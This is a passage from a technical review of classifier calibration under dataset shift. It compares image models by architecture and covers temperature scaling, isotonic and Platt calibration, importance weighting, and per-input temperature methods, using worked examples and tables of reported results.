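- It uses a single distribution throughout, so it gives no guarantee for inputs that were absent from training.
- It assumes unlimited data and computation, and it doesn't show that ordinary training methods find a network with nearly the lowest loss.
- It gives no guidance on how large $k$ is for a real network, and its guarantee is weaker for small groups.

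Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that multicalibration results automatically from training, and they knew of no experiments that had measured it in large networks trained on massive datasets. A model may come close to minimising its loss on a huge pretraining dataset but then fit a few thousand labelled examples perfectly during fine-tuning, and the theory predicts miscalibration in that situation.

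### The case for architecture

Minderer and colleagues concluded by elimination that architecture explains the difference. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViT was better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy. Enlarging BiT, or pretraining it on more data or for longer, did not make it as well calibrated as ViT. On corrupted images, ECE also rose most slowly in the ViT and MLP-Mixer families.

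ViT and MLP-Mixer, unlike most of the other families, don't use convolutions. The early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels. ViT cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other, and MLP-Mixer also combines information from distant patches. Minderer and colleagues speculate that this difference in how networks process spatial information affects calibration.

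Ruling out size and amount of pretraining doesn't show that architecture explains the difference, because the families also differ in their pretraining objectives, data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). SimCLR and BiT are both built on ResNets, yet their calibration can differ at equal accuracy. MLP-Mixer's good calibration also disappeared when Naganuma and Hataya tested versions pretrained on much less data. The tests that ruled out pretraining data and duration as explanations were in-distribution, so they don't establish why the calibration of ViT and MLP-Mixer held up better under corruption.

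### Underconfident models that seem to improve under shift

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested whether the 2021 findings still held for newer designs. They compared three newer image models with three established ones on ImageNet, 95 corrupted versions of it (19 kinds of corruption at five strengths), ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

| Model | Design | Pretraining before ImageNet |
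|---|---|---|
| **Established** | | |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None |
| Swin | Transformer | None |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | ImageNet-21k |
| **Newer** | | |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k |
| BEiT-Base | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, starting with hidden parts of images to predict |
| EVA-Small | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, with hidden parts of images to predict |

On ordinary photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident, which made them worse calibrated than the established models. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. As corruption grew stronger, the established models' ECE rose as usual, but the newer models' ECE fell, even though they also made more mistakes.

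An invented example shows how that can happen. Model A starts out underconfident by 9 points, and models B and C start out calibrated. With each step up in corruption severity, all three lose 4 points of accuracy, but average confidence falls by 1 point for A and B and by 3 points for C. In this example, each model's calibration errors have the same sign at every confidence level, so its ECE is the size of the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy.

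| Corruption strength | Accuracy of all three | ECE of A | ECE of B | ECE of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Model A's confidence responds to corruption exactly as Model B's does. A's calibration seems to improve until it looks perfect at strength 3 because the error that the shift adds cancels A's initial error. Only Model C is robust, in the sense that its confidence falls nearly as fast as its accuracy.

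Minderer and colleagues had already seen this cancellation in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the one family in their study that was strongly underconfident on clean images. Its ECE fell under corruption, but after temperature scaling on clean images it rose, as in every other family. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence. When they trained another EfficientNet with several amounts of label smoothing, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on the strength of the corruption. They concluded that such models are biased towards a particular level of shift rather than better calibrated in general.

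Hekler and colleagues found that on ImageNet-V2 the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the established models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Cancellation explains much of this difference, because the newer models started out underconfident and a rise in confidence relative to accuracy reduced their error. If they were still underconfident on ImageNet-V2, their confidence rose relative to accuracy about as much as the established models' did, and the two groups differed mainly in their calibration before the shift.

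The newer models' head start doesn't explain the whole difference. Across all the shifts, they moved only slightly towards overconfidence, while the established models moved much further. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the established models' calibration deteriorated badly, while the newer models' ECE stayed stable. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift. Recalibrating on clean images removes most of the head start, but the newer models still had lower ECE than the established ones under severe shift afterwards. They therefore seem to combine some of A's behaviour with some of C's.

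A user who expects strong corruption might still prefer model A, whose ECE averages 0.036 over the five corrupted levels, compared with 0.09 for model B. But A is poorly calibrated on ordinary inputs, where a system that uses its confidence to send doubtful cases for review would send too many. The user would also have to guess the strength of the shift correctly.

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, the scale and diversity of pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible reasons for the underconfidence, but they don't isolate the cause. The amount of pretraining data is unlikely to be the whole cause, because ViT wasn't underconfident after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which is the same collection as ImageNet-22k. A lack of convolutions is also unlikely to be the whole cause, because ConvNeXt uses them and was still underconfident.

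### Convolutional networks on medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical tasks, starting from ImageNet weights. They first trained only a new final layer, then the whole network, with smaller changes to the early layers.

| Images | Number of images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | 2 |
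| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

The two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks, the opposite of what the 2021 explanation predicts. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because the signs of disease are often small local patterns or textures. But the convolutional networks were also more accurate on every task, so accuracy rather than architecture may explain their better calibration. The ECE on the ultrasound task is also imprecise because there were only 780 images. Even so, agreement across four kinds of image is good evidence that transformers aren't better calibrated in general.

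The skin-lesion task included a test under shift, with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and black corners. ECE now rose with the error rate in all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's accuracy and calibration deteriorated least, but ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE. ConvNeXt also did much better than ResNet, which is also convolutional, so convolution doesn't explain all of its advantage.

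The same designs whose calibration had seemed to improve under corruption on ImageNet got worse on skin images. Hekler and colleagues infer that the earlier robustness came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from architecture. Fine-tuning may also have removed the initial underconfidence, leaving nothing to cancel the overconfidence that the shift added.

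## Why temperature scaling fails when the data shift

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a classifier's confidence after training. It takes little compute and usually works well on data like the training data. Guo and colleagues, who introduced it as a calibration method, used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. They assumed that the test data come from the same distribution as the examples used for fitting, an assumption that dataset shift violates.

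### Fitting the temperature

An engineer runs the model once on labelled examples that it didn't train on and saves the logits $z$. The engineer then searches for the single positive number $T$ that gives the probabilities $\text{softmax}(z/T)$ the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL). The model's weights don't change. The search takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is the only number to find.

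Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, which keeps the logits in the same order. When $T = 2$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the first class still has the largest logit. Temperature scaling therefore never changes the predicted class or the accuracy.

Suppose a two-class model gives its chosen class a logit 3 higher than the other on each of 1,000 held-out examples. Its confidence is then 0.95 each time, but only 900 of its answers are correct.

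| $T$ | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.95 | 0.349 |
| 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.351 |

The lowest NLL is at $T = 1.37$, where confidence equals accuracy. Real logit gaps vary from one example to the next. Let $d_i$ be the gap on example $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, so that $\sigma(d_i/T)$ is the confidence after scaling. Setting the derivative of the NLL to zero gives the condition that the best $T$ satisfies:

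$$\sum_i d_i\,\bigl(a_i - \sigma(d_i/T)\bigr) = 0$$

In words, the differences between accuracy and confidence average to zero over the held-out examples, with larger gaps counting for more. This single equation constrains only the average over that set, so confidence can still be wrong within particular groups of inputs.

### What one number can and cannot correct

Temperature scaling keeps a model calibrated under any covariate shift if the model's logit gaps are all too large by the same factor. The ideal gap for an answer with probability $r$ of being correct is $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, and dividing the model's gaps by that factor makes its confidence right for every input. For example, the synthetic model described earlier predicted $1/(1+e^{-5x})$ when the true probability was $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so setting $T = 5$ corrects it at every $x$.

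Temperature scaling can fail when errors differ between groups. Suppose the 1,000 examples above consist of the two groups from earlier, with 800 from A (95% right) and 200 from B (70% right). The model's confidence of 0.95 is correct for A, but scaling lowers it to 0.90 for both groups. This leaves the model underconfident by 5 points on A and still overconfident by 20 on B. The result is the coarse model, whose ECE is zero only because the two errors cancel.

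Reversing the mix doubles the best temperature to 2.73, although the model has not changed. Even the new temperature is wrong for both groups, since it gives every input a confidence of 0.75.

### Why the best temperature changes

Desai and Durrett measured how much the best temperature differs between familiar and shifted text. The table gives the best temperature for each dataset and the ECE, in percentage points, before and after scaling. For the shifted datasets, the "after" figures use the temperature from the matching familiar dataset, since a user would normally have no labels from the new source.

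| Test data | Best $T$, BERT | ECE, BERT | Best $T$, RoBERTa | ECE, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | | | | |
| SNLI | 1.20 | 2.54 → 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.93 → 0.84 |
| Quora | 1.34 | 2.71 → 0.97 | 1.39 | 2.33 → 0.88 |
| SWAG | 0.99 | 2.49 → 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.76 → 0.76 |
| **Shifted** | | | | |
| MNLI | 1.41 | 7.03 → 3.61 | 1.25 | 3.62 → 1.46 |
| Twitter | 2.91 | 8.51 → 7.15 | 2.79 | 9.55 → 7.86 |
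| HellaSWAG | 3.61 | 12.62 → 12.83 | 2.77 | 11.93 → 11.22 |

RoBERTa's best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. In a two-class case with a logit gap of 3, these would give confidences of 0.94 and 0.75. A user who kept the SWAG temperature would therefore leave most of the overconfidence in place. The correction worked best where the temperature hardly needed to change. From SNLI to MNLI it removed about half of BERT's calibration error and 60% of RoBERTa's, but on the other two pairs, where the best temperature at least doubled, it never removed more than 18%. (One figure is puzzling. A temperature of 0.99 barely alters any confidence, so it can't explain the fall in BERT's ECE on SWAG. Perhaps the five training runs needed different temperatures.)

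*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes the mismatch to difficulty. Shifted test sets are usually harder than the set used for fitting, so the best correction is different. Difficulty isn't the only factor, because two shifts that lower accuracy equally can need different temperatures. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad categories such as "dog" from some subtypes and tested them on others. On one ImageNet task, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 30 points on the new subtypes, but its confidence fell by only 11. Corruptions that lowered accuracy by the same amount lowered confidence by 19 points, so the network would need a higher temperature for new subtypes than for corrupted images.

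Fitting a temperature on the familiar subtypes lowered this network's ECE on the new ones only from 0.217 to 0.178. A temperature fitted on the new subtypes removed most of the calibration error, but choosing it requires knowing which inputs are new. On iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, the network was already badly overconfident on familiar species, and a temperature fitted on those species lowered ECE on new ones much more, from 0.193 to 0.083. In both cases, the temperature fitted on familiar data mainly corrected error that existed before the shift.

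Temperature scaling therefore gives almost no help under shift to a model that is already calibrated on familiar data. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), classifiers of blood images had an ECE of 0.004 on data from the original source, so the fitted temperature was about 1. On images from other scanners, that temperature lowered ECE only from 0.348 to 0.315, while one fitted on labels from the new scanners lowered it to 0.070. Lehmann and colleagues found the same with satellite images. Temperatures fitted on 400 clean images slightly raised the average ECE under medium cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403 for satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general ones.

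### What it repairs in small and larger models

Dan and Roth applied temperature scaling to their five sizes of BERT, again fitting the temperatures on the familiar dataset. They chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on held-out data, rather than the lowest NLL, so they tuned the correction to the measure they reported. ECE is in percentage points.

| Model | SNLI to MNLI, before | SNLI to MNLI, after | Quora to Twitter, before | Quora to Twitter, after |
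|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 19.64 | 18.34 | 8.89 | 7.70 |
| Mini | 15.61 | 12.92 | 10.03 | 8.07 |
| Small | 14.55 | 11.16 | 9.01 | 7.50 |
| Medium | 15.43 | 9.38 | 8.84 | 7.62 |
| BERT-base | 7.25 | 4.06 | 7.59 | 7.09 |

On MNLI, the share of calibration error that temperature scaling removed rose steadily with model size, from 7% for Tiny to 44% for BERT-base. Scaling therefore widened the gap between them, leaving Tiny's ECE 4.5 times as high as BERT-base's. On this task, temperature scaling did not make up for the small size of the encoder.

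Temperature scaling can work on MNLI. When Dan and Roth trained the models and fitted the temperature on MNLI, every model's ECE there fell below 2, and Tiny's was 1.80. When they trained Tiny on SNLI instead, scaling removed a similar amount of error on MNLI (1.30 points) and SNLI (1.47). The other 18 points of error on MNLI came from the shift, and the SNLI examples contained no information about them.

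The pattern didn't hold on tweets, where temperature scaling reduced calibration error by 7% for BERT-base and by 13% to 20% for the smaller models. After scaling, the calibration errors of all five models were within a point of one another. So the results don't support a general rule that temperature scaling transfers better in larger models.

*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) found a more favourable result for large pretrained models that, like CLIP, learned from images and text. Before scaling, these models were not always better calibrated than models trained on ImageNet. After scaling, they stayed well calibrated on ImageNet-R and on a set of sketches, while the ECE of the ImageNet models rose to 0.15. One would expect this if broad pretraining makes the logits too large or too small by roughly the same factor on many kinds of image.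 But as with CLIP earlier, these images may not have been much of a shift for the pretrained models.

### When the correction does harm

Hekler and colleagues found cases where temperature scaling made calibration clearly worse. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it cut ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, and from 0.038 to 0.021 for ViT. On corrupted photographs, however, it raised the ECE of EVA, another newer model, by 0.018 at the second-strongest corruption level and 0.034 at the strongest.

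The newer models start out underconfident, as described in the previous section, so their fitted temperature is below 1 and scaling raises their confidence. Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy as well. Let $u$ be the model's underconfidence on familiar data and $s$ the amount by which a shift raises its confidence relative to its accuracy. If the correction adds $u$ to the confidence everywhere and all the errors have the same sign, the calibration errors on the shifted data are

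$$\text{uncorrected: } |s - u| \qquad\qquad \text{corrected: } s$$

The correction makes calibration worse once $s$ is more than half of $u$. In the earlier table of invented models, correcting model A on clean images turns it into model B. This lowers ECE from 0.06 to 0.03 at corruption strength 1, but raises it from 0.03 to 0.06 at strength 2 and from 0 to 0.09 at strength 3.

For a model that starts out overconfident by $o$, the error is $s + o$ before the correction and $s$ after it, so the correction helps at any strength of shift. This matches what Hekler and colleagues found. ResNet and ViT improved on both ImageNet-V2 and the much harder ImageNet-A, though by less on ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt improved on ImageNet-V2 but got worse on ImageNet-A, and EVA got worse on both.

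Older designs can be underconfident too. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to detect two conditions in chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. All four fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82, so scaling made the predictions more confident. It hardly changed ECE on the new X-rays, and the Brier score stayed the same or got slightly worse.

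Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the networks' confidence in their wrong answers, which rose in all four cases, for example from 0.72 to 0.76. This rise was inevitable, because any temperature below 1 raises every confidence and leaves the same answers wrong. It is still harmful if doctors act on those answers, but it isn't separate evidence that the correction failed to transfer. The fitting set had only 202 images, so the temperatures are also imprecise, and the underconfidence may be partly due to chance.

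Leaving a model underconfident worsens its calibration on ordinary inputs. Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they replaced their linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a method that averages over many possible classifiers. The Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

### More flexible calibrators

Perhaps one number is simply too crude. Several methods can make more complicated corrections:

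- **Platt scaling** multiplies the logit by one number and adds another.
- **Vector scaling** does this separately for each class.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a staircase that maps each confidence to the accuracy observed near it and never goes down.
- **Spline calibration** fits a smooth curve for the same purpose.
- **Ensemble temperature scaling** mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for every class.

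Calibration methods more flexible than temperature scaling sometimes work better on unshifted data. Isotonic regression and splines beat temperature scaling for every model that Hekler and colleagues tested on ImageNet. More flexible methods can also do much worse. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, Guo and colleagues got an ECE of 0.013 with both temperature scaling and vector scaling, but 0.255 with matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters and overfitted the held-out set.

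Under shift, the advantage shrank or reversed. At the two strongest levels of corruption, isotonic regression, splines and ensemble temperature scaling all raised EVA's ECE, as plain temperature scaling did. At the strongest level, plain and ensemble temperature scaling calibrated ViT better than isotonic regression and splines did. Su and colleagues found that vector scaling transferred worse than a single temperature on three of their four datasets. On one of those three, ECE on new subtypes was 0.253 with vector scaling and 0.196 with temperature scaling.

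More flexibility doesn't address the cause. With unlimited held-out data, a perfectly flexible curve would map each confidence $v$ to $\text{accuracy}_p(v)$, the model's accuracy at that confidence on familiar data. On shifted data its calibration error would still be the average of

$$\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_q(v) - \text{accuracy}_p(v)\,\bigr|$$

and no amount of familiar data reduces that difference. In the two-group example, the logit gap is 3 for both groups, so every curve gives them the same confidence.

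Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often corrections make calibration worse. They asked eight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to state the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight kinds of task from arithmetic to summarisation. They fitted each correction on one task and applied it to another, for 448 combinations.

| Correction fitted on another task | ECE | Share of cases with a worse Brier score |
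|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.349 | 33% |

Platt scaling does worse because its added number depends on how often answers were correct on the first task, which may be quite different on the second. In a fifth of the fits, the multiplier fell almost to zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same probability. Each fit used only 24 labelled answers, so a larger set might narrow the difference between the methods. Temperature scaling's failure rate was low partly because the original probabilities had an ECE of 0.393, which left a lot of error to remove.

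Among four stronger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose original probabilities were better, Platt scaling worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method using only labelled familiar data and unlabelled new data can guarantee calibration unless it assumes something about the shift. If all the new inputs look identical, for example, the model's answers to them could be correct 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and the available data would be the same in both cases. Any method would therefore give the same probability in both cases, and it would be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

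### When temperature scaling is still a sound choice

If the held-out examples resemble the inputs the model will receive, plain temperature scaling is a good default, especially when labels are scarce. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable of the four methods that Hekler and colleagues tested on medical datasets without shift.

When some shift is likely, the fitted temperature gives a rough idea of whether the correction will help. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which is usually the right direction, so it tends to help even though most of the new error remains. There are exceptions, such as the ad-click network described earlier, whose calibration got worse. A temperature near 1 changes little and offers no protection. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. It should still help under mild shift, as it did for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2, but someone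 who expects severe shift has reason to keep the original probabilities, or at least to compare both versions on shifted examples first.

Temperature scaling can't restore a confidence ranking that shift has damaged. With two classes it never changes which answers have higher confidence than others, so a user who rejects the least confident 10% will reject the same answers as before. (With more classes the order can change, but the fitting doesn't aim to improve it.)

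Stable accuracy on the new data also doesn't mean that the old temperature still fits. Afrin and Shihab describe a perfectly calibrated model that assigns probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often. If the shift swaps the two groups' true frequencies, half of the cases are still positive overall, but every probability is now wrong by 0.5. Detecting this requires labels from the new data, and anyone with those labels can fit a new temperature. In the language-model experiment, using 16 labels from the new task lowered the share of harmful corrections from 13% to 9%.

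## Recalibration methods that use information about the shift

Plain temperature scaling uses only labelled examples from the original source. Other methods also use unlabelled inputs from the new source, its class frequencies, labelled data from several sources, or a measure of how unusual each input is. Afrin and Shihab proved that any method without labels from the new source must assume something about the shift. A false assumption can make calibration worse.

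### Weighting familiar examples to resemble the new data

Suppose a hospital has labelled scans from its old patients and unlabelled scans from new ones. If the change is a covariate shift, the old labels are still valid, but the old set has the wrong mix of scans. Importance weighting corrects the mix. It multiplies the loss on each old example by the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) states the result behind the method:

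$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[w(x)\,\ell(f(x), y)\bigr]$$

The left side is the average loss on the new data, which nobody can compute without new labels. The right side needs only the old labels and the weights, so an engineer can choose the temperature that minimises it.

In the earlier example of groups A and B, where the weights are 0.25 and 4, the weighted fit finds 2.73, the best temperature for the new mix, without any new labels. It still gives both groups the same confidence.

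In practice the density ratio is unknown. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate it by training a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of each and gives $x$ a probability $g(x)$ of coming from the source, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{g(x)}$$

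An input with $g = 0.2$ gets a weight of 4, and one with $g = 0.01$ gets 99. If the second value should have been 0.02, the correct weight is 49, so an error of 0.01 in the discriminator's output roughly doubles the weight. Park and colleagues' error bound multiplies the discriminator's squared error by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. This factor is 625 when $U$ is 4 and about 43 million when $U$ is 80.

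Weighting therefore fails when the two sets barely overlap. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the source and 80% of the target. Among 1,000 source examples, the ten from B have a weight of 80 each and largely determine the temperature. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is the number of equally weighted examples that would give a similarly precise estimate. It is about 308 in the original example but only 16 here. If the source contains nobody from group B, no set of weights can represent that group.

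Park and colleagues trained networks on one image dataset and tested them on another. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the last row uses pictures of office objects.

| Source → target | Error rate | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, weighting | ECE, weighting and matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 47% | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
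| SVHN → MNIST | 34% | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST → USPS | 23% | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 70% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR photographs → Amazon pictures | 70% | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weighting removed most of the calibration error in the shift from USPS to MNIST, but it did much worse than plain temperature scaling in the shift from MNIST to SVHN. Most of the MNIST digits had weights close to zero, so very few examples influenced the temperature, and the result varied widely between runs. On the office objects, both corrections made the network almost fully confident, which we can infer from its ECE being nearly as high as its error rate.

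The method in the last column adds a step that trains the network's features until the discriminator can no longer separate source data from target data. This makes the source and target features overlap more and keeps the weights moderate. The method gave the lowest ECE in four of the five rows, although overlapping features don't guarantee that the source labels still apply to the target.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, instead shrink the large weights by raising every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which they choose together with the temperature. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight of 100 becomes 10. They also use the fact that the weights should average 1 to reduce the random variation in the estimate.

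They tested this on networks that had already used unlabelled target images during training. Such training, known as domain adaptation, had made the networks more accurate on the target but worse calibrated. On pictures of everyday objects in several styles, one of these networks had an average ECE of 0.227 without correction, 0.175 with temperature scaling and 0.180 with Park and colleagues' weighting. The new method lowered it to 0.116, while a temperature fitted on target labels reached 0.061. The method therefore closed about half of the gap between ordinary temperature scaling and having the labels. (Wang and colleagues chose the temperature by weighted ECE, the measure they report. The formula above covers losses that average over single predictions, which ECE doesn't, so this step is a heuristic.)

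Natural changes of task can leave no overlap between the old and new data. Afrin and Shihab applied importance weighting in their test of language models that judge other models' answers, estimating the weights from the words in each question. The discriminator typically separated the old task from the new one perfectly. Every old question looked about equally unlike the new ones, so the weights were nearly equal after capping and rescaling, and weighting changed almost nothing. Weighted and unweighted Platt scaling both had an ECE of 0.371. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which could be mistaken for a sign that the weighting had worked.

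The method worked when Afrin and Shihab constructed a shift with enough overlap. Weighting cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, which was as good as using the true weights. The method may have failed on the real tasks only because it compared questions by their words, since a model's internal features might overlap more.

### Adjusting the odds for new class frequencies

The Bayes' rule correction for label shift, described earlier, needs only the old and new class frequencies. With two classes,

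$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}$$

where the prior odds are the overall odds of a positive case. Suppose a screening model learned from data in which 10% of cases were positive, and a clinic uses it where 35% are. The prior odds rise from 0.11 to 0.54, a factor of about 4.8. A prediction of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, which become 2.08, a probability of about 0.68. The answer changes from negative to positive, which temperature scaling can never do.

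A clinic that doesn't know its new frequency of positive cases can estimate it from unlabelled cases, using a form of expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts with the old frequency as its estimate, corrects every prediction to match that estimate, takes the average corrected probability as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This works only if the model was calibrated before the shift and positive cases still look the same. If the clinic has more positive cases because patients now arrive at a later stage of the disease, the second condition fails.

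Afrin and Shihab tested the correction on artificial and natural shifts. When they lowered the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points and changed nothing else, the correction cut the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173 with known frequencies and to 0.214 with estimated ones. On real changes of task, they applied the estimated correction after Platt scaling, and ECE rose from 0.371 to 0.439. No other method in the study had a worse average Brier score than no correction. They estimated the frequencies from only 16 unlabelled answers per new task, so poor estimates may explain part of the harm. But a change from arithmetic to summarisation can also change how reliable a given score is, which adjusting for class frequencies cannot correct.

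### Predicting a temperature from several domains

Some organisations have labelled data from several hospitals, laboratories or regions. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* uses such data to learn how the best temperature depends on the input:

1. Fit a separate temperature on labelled data from each domain.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an example's domain temperature from the features the network computes for it.
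3. For a new input, predict a temperature from its features and divide the logits by it.

The user doesn't have to say which domain a new input comes from. A blurred photograph tends to have features like those of other blurred photographs, so it gets a similar temperature.

One test used microscope images of cells, with each laboratory experiment as a domain. The researchers fitted the method on four experiments and tested it on 14 others. On the new experiments, a ResNet-50 had an average ECE of 0.262 without correction, 0.138 with a single temperature and 0.053 with predicted temperatures. Predicted temperatures also lowered ECE on the four experiments used for fitting, from 0.098 to 0.029. The method could improve calibration on both groups because it could give different domains different temperatures.

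The gain was smaller for networks that were already well calibrated. On corrupted ImageNet photographs from domains not used for fitting, a ViT-Base had an ECE of 0.041 without correction, 0.040 with a single temperature and 0.039 with predicted temperatures. A pretrained BiT network improved more, from 0.063 without correction to 0.043 with predicted temperatures, although a single temperature raised its ECE to 0.065.

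The regression has no basis for predicting a temperature if the new domain resembles none of the old ones. Roschewitz and colleagues consider the method's requirements highly impractical, because a developer needs labelled data from several domains, and those domains must capture the shifts that will occur in use. This objection is weaker for a company that already runs a model at many sites.

### Setting a temperature by how unusual each input is

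A developer with one labelled dataset and no information about the coming shift can still measure how unusual each input looks to the network. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, do this with distances to the training data, a method they call density-aware calibration. The temperature for an input is

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0 \text{ for every layer } l$$

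where $s_l(x)$ is the distance from the input's features in layer $l$ to those of its $k$-th nearest training example. The researchers used values of $k$ between 10 and 200. They fit the weights on held-out familiar data, and forbid negative weights for the distances so that a more distant input never gets more confidence for being distant.

For example, suppose the method uses one layer and learns $T = 1 + 2s$. A clear photograph at distance 0.2 gets a temperature of 1.4, while a foggy one at distance 1 gets 3. If both have a logit gap of 3 between two classes, their confidences are 0.90 and 0.73. Plain temperature scaling would give both the same confidence.

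Tomani and colleagues averaged ECE over clean and artificially corrupted images. Adding the density-aware step before temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.115 to 0.065 for a VGG16 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.072 to 0.044 for a pretrained BiT on ImageNet. The ECE of an Xception network stayed at about 0.088. For a pretrained ViT-Base, temperature scaling alone raised ECE from 0.038 to 0.042, and adding the density-aware step brought it back to 0.038.

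The weights come from familiar data, which contain few distant inputs, so the method assumes that errors keep increasing with distance beyond the range of those data. It also works only if the features change when accuracy falls. If a network computes almost the same features for a cloudy image as for a clear one, the temperature will hardly rise, even if the network makes many more mistakes on the cloudy image.

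Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use the size of the logits instead of distances. They compute an energy for each input:

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy for logits of 2, 1 and 0 is −2.41. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −7.41, so the energy contains information that is missing from the confidence. In tests on CIFAR-10, energy tended to rise as corruption grew stronger and accuracy fell.

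The method starts from the ordinary temperature $T_0$ and adjusts it for each input:

$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{correct}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{incorrect}}(F(x))$$

Here $P_{\text{correct}}$ and $P_{\text{incorrect}}$ are bell curves fitted to the energies of correct and incorrect answers. The method chooses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise squared error. An energy typical of correct answers lowers the temperature, which raises confidence.

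To fit the energy method, Kim and Kwon added images that belong to none of the model's classes, so every prediction on them counts as incorrect. They used 100 such images for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 3,500 for ImageNet. Averaged over clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a DenseNet's ECE was 0.129 without correction, 0.093 with temperature scaling and 0.045 with the energy method. On ImageNet the improvement over temperature scaling was much smaller, from 0.055 to 0.049. But temperature scaling was fitted without the added images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the energy formula and how much from the images.

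### Adding unrelated photographs to the calibration set

Roschewitz and colleagues made that comparison in their test of ten calibrators on eight tasks with natural shifts. They gave ordinary calibrators the same unrelated images as the energy method, mainly close-up photographs of textures. They labeled each texture photograph with equal probability for every class. They used about one texture photograph for every ten examples in the calibration set, which gave a good balance between familiar and shifted data for most calibrators and tasks.

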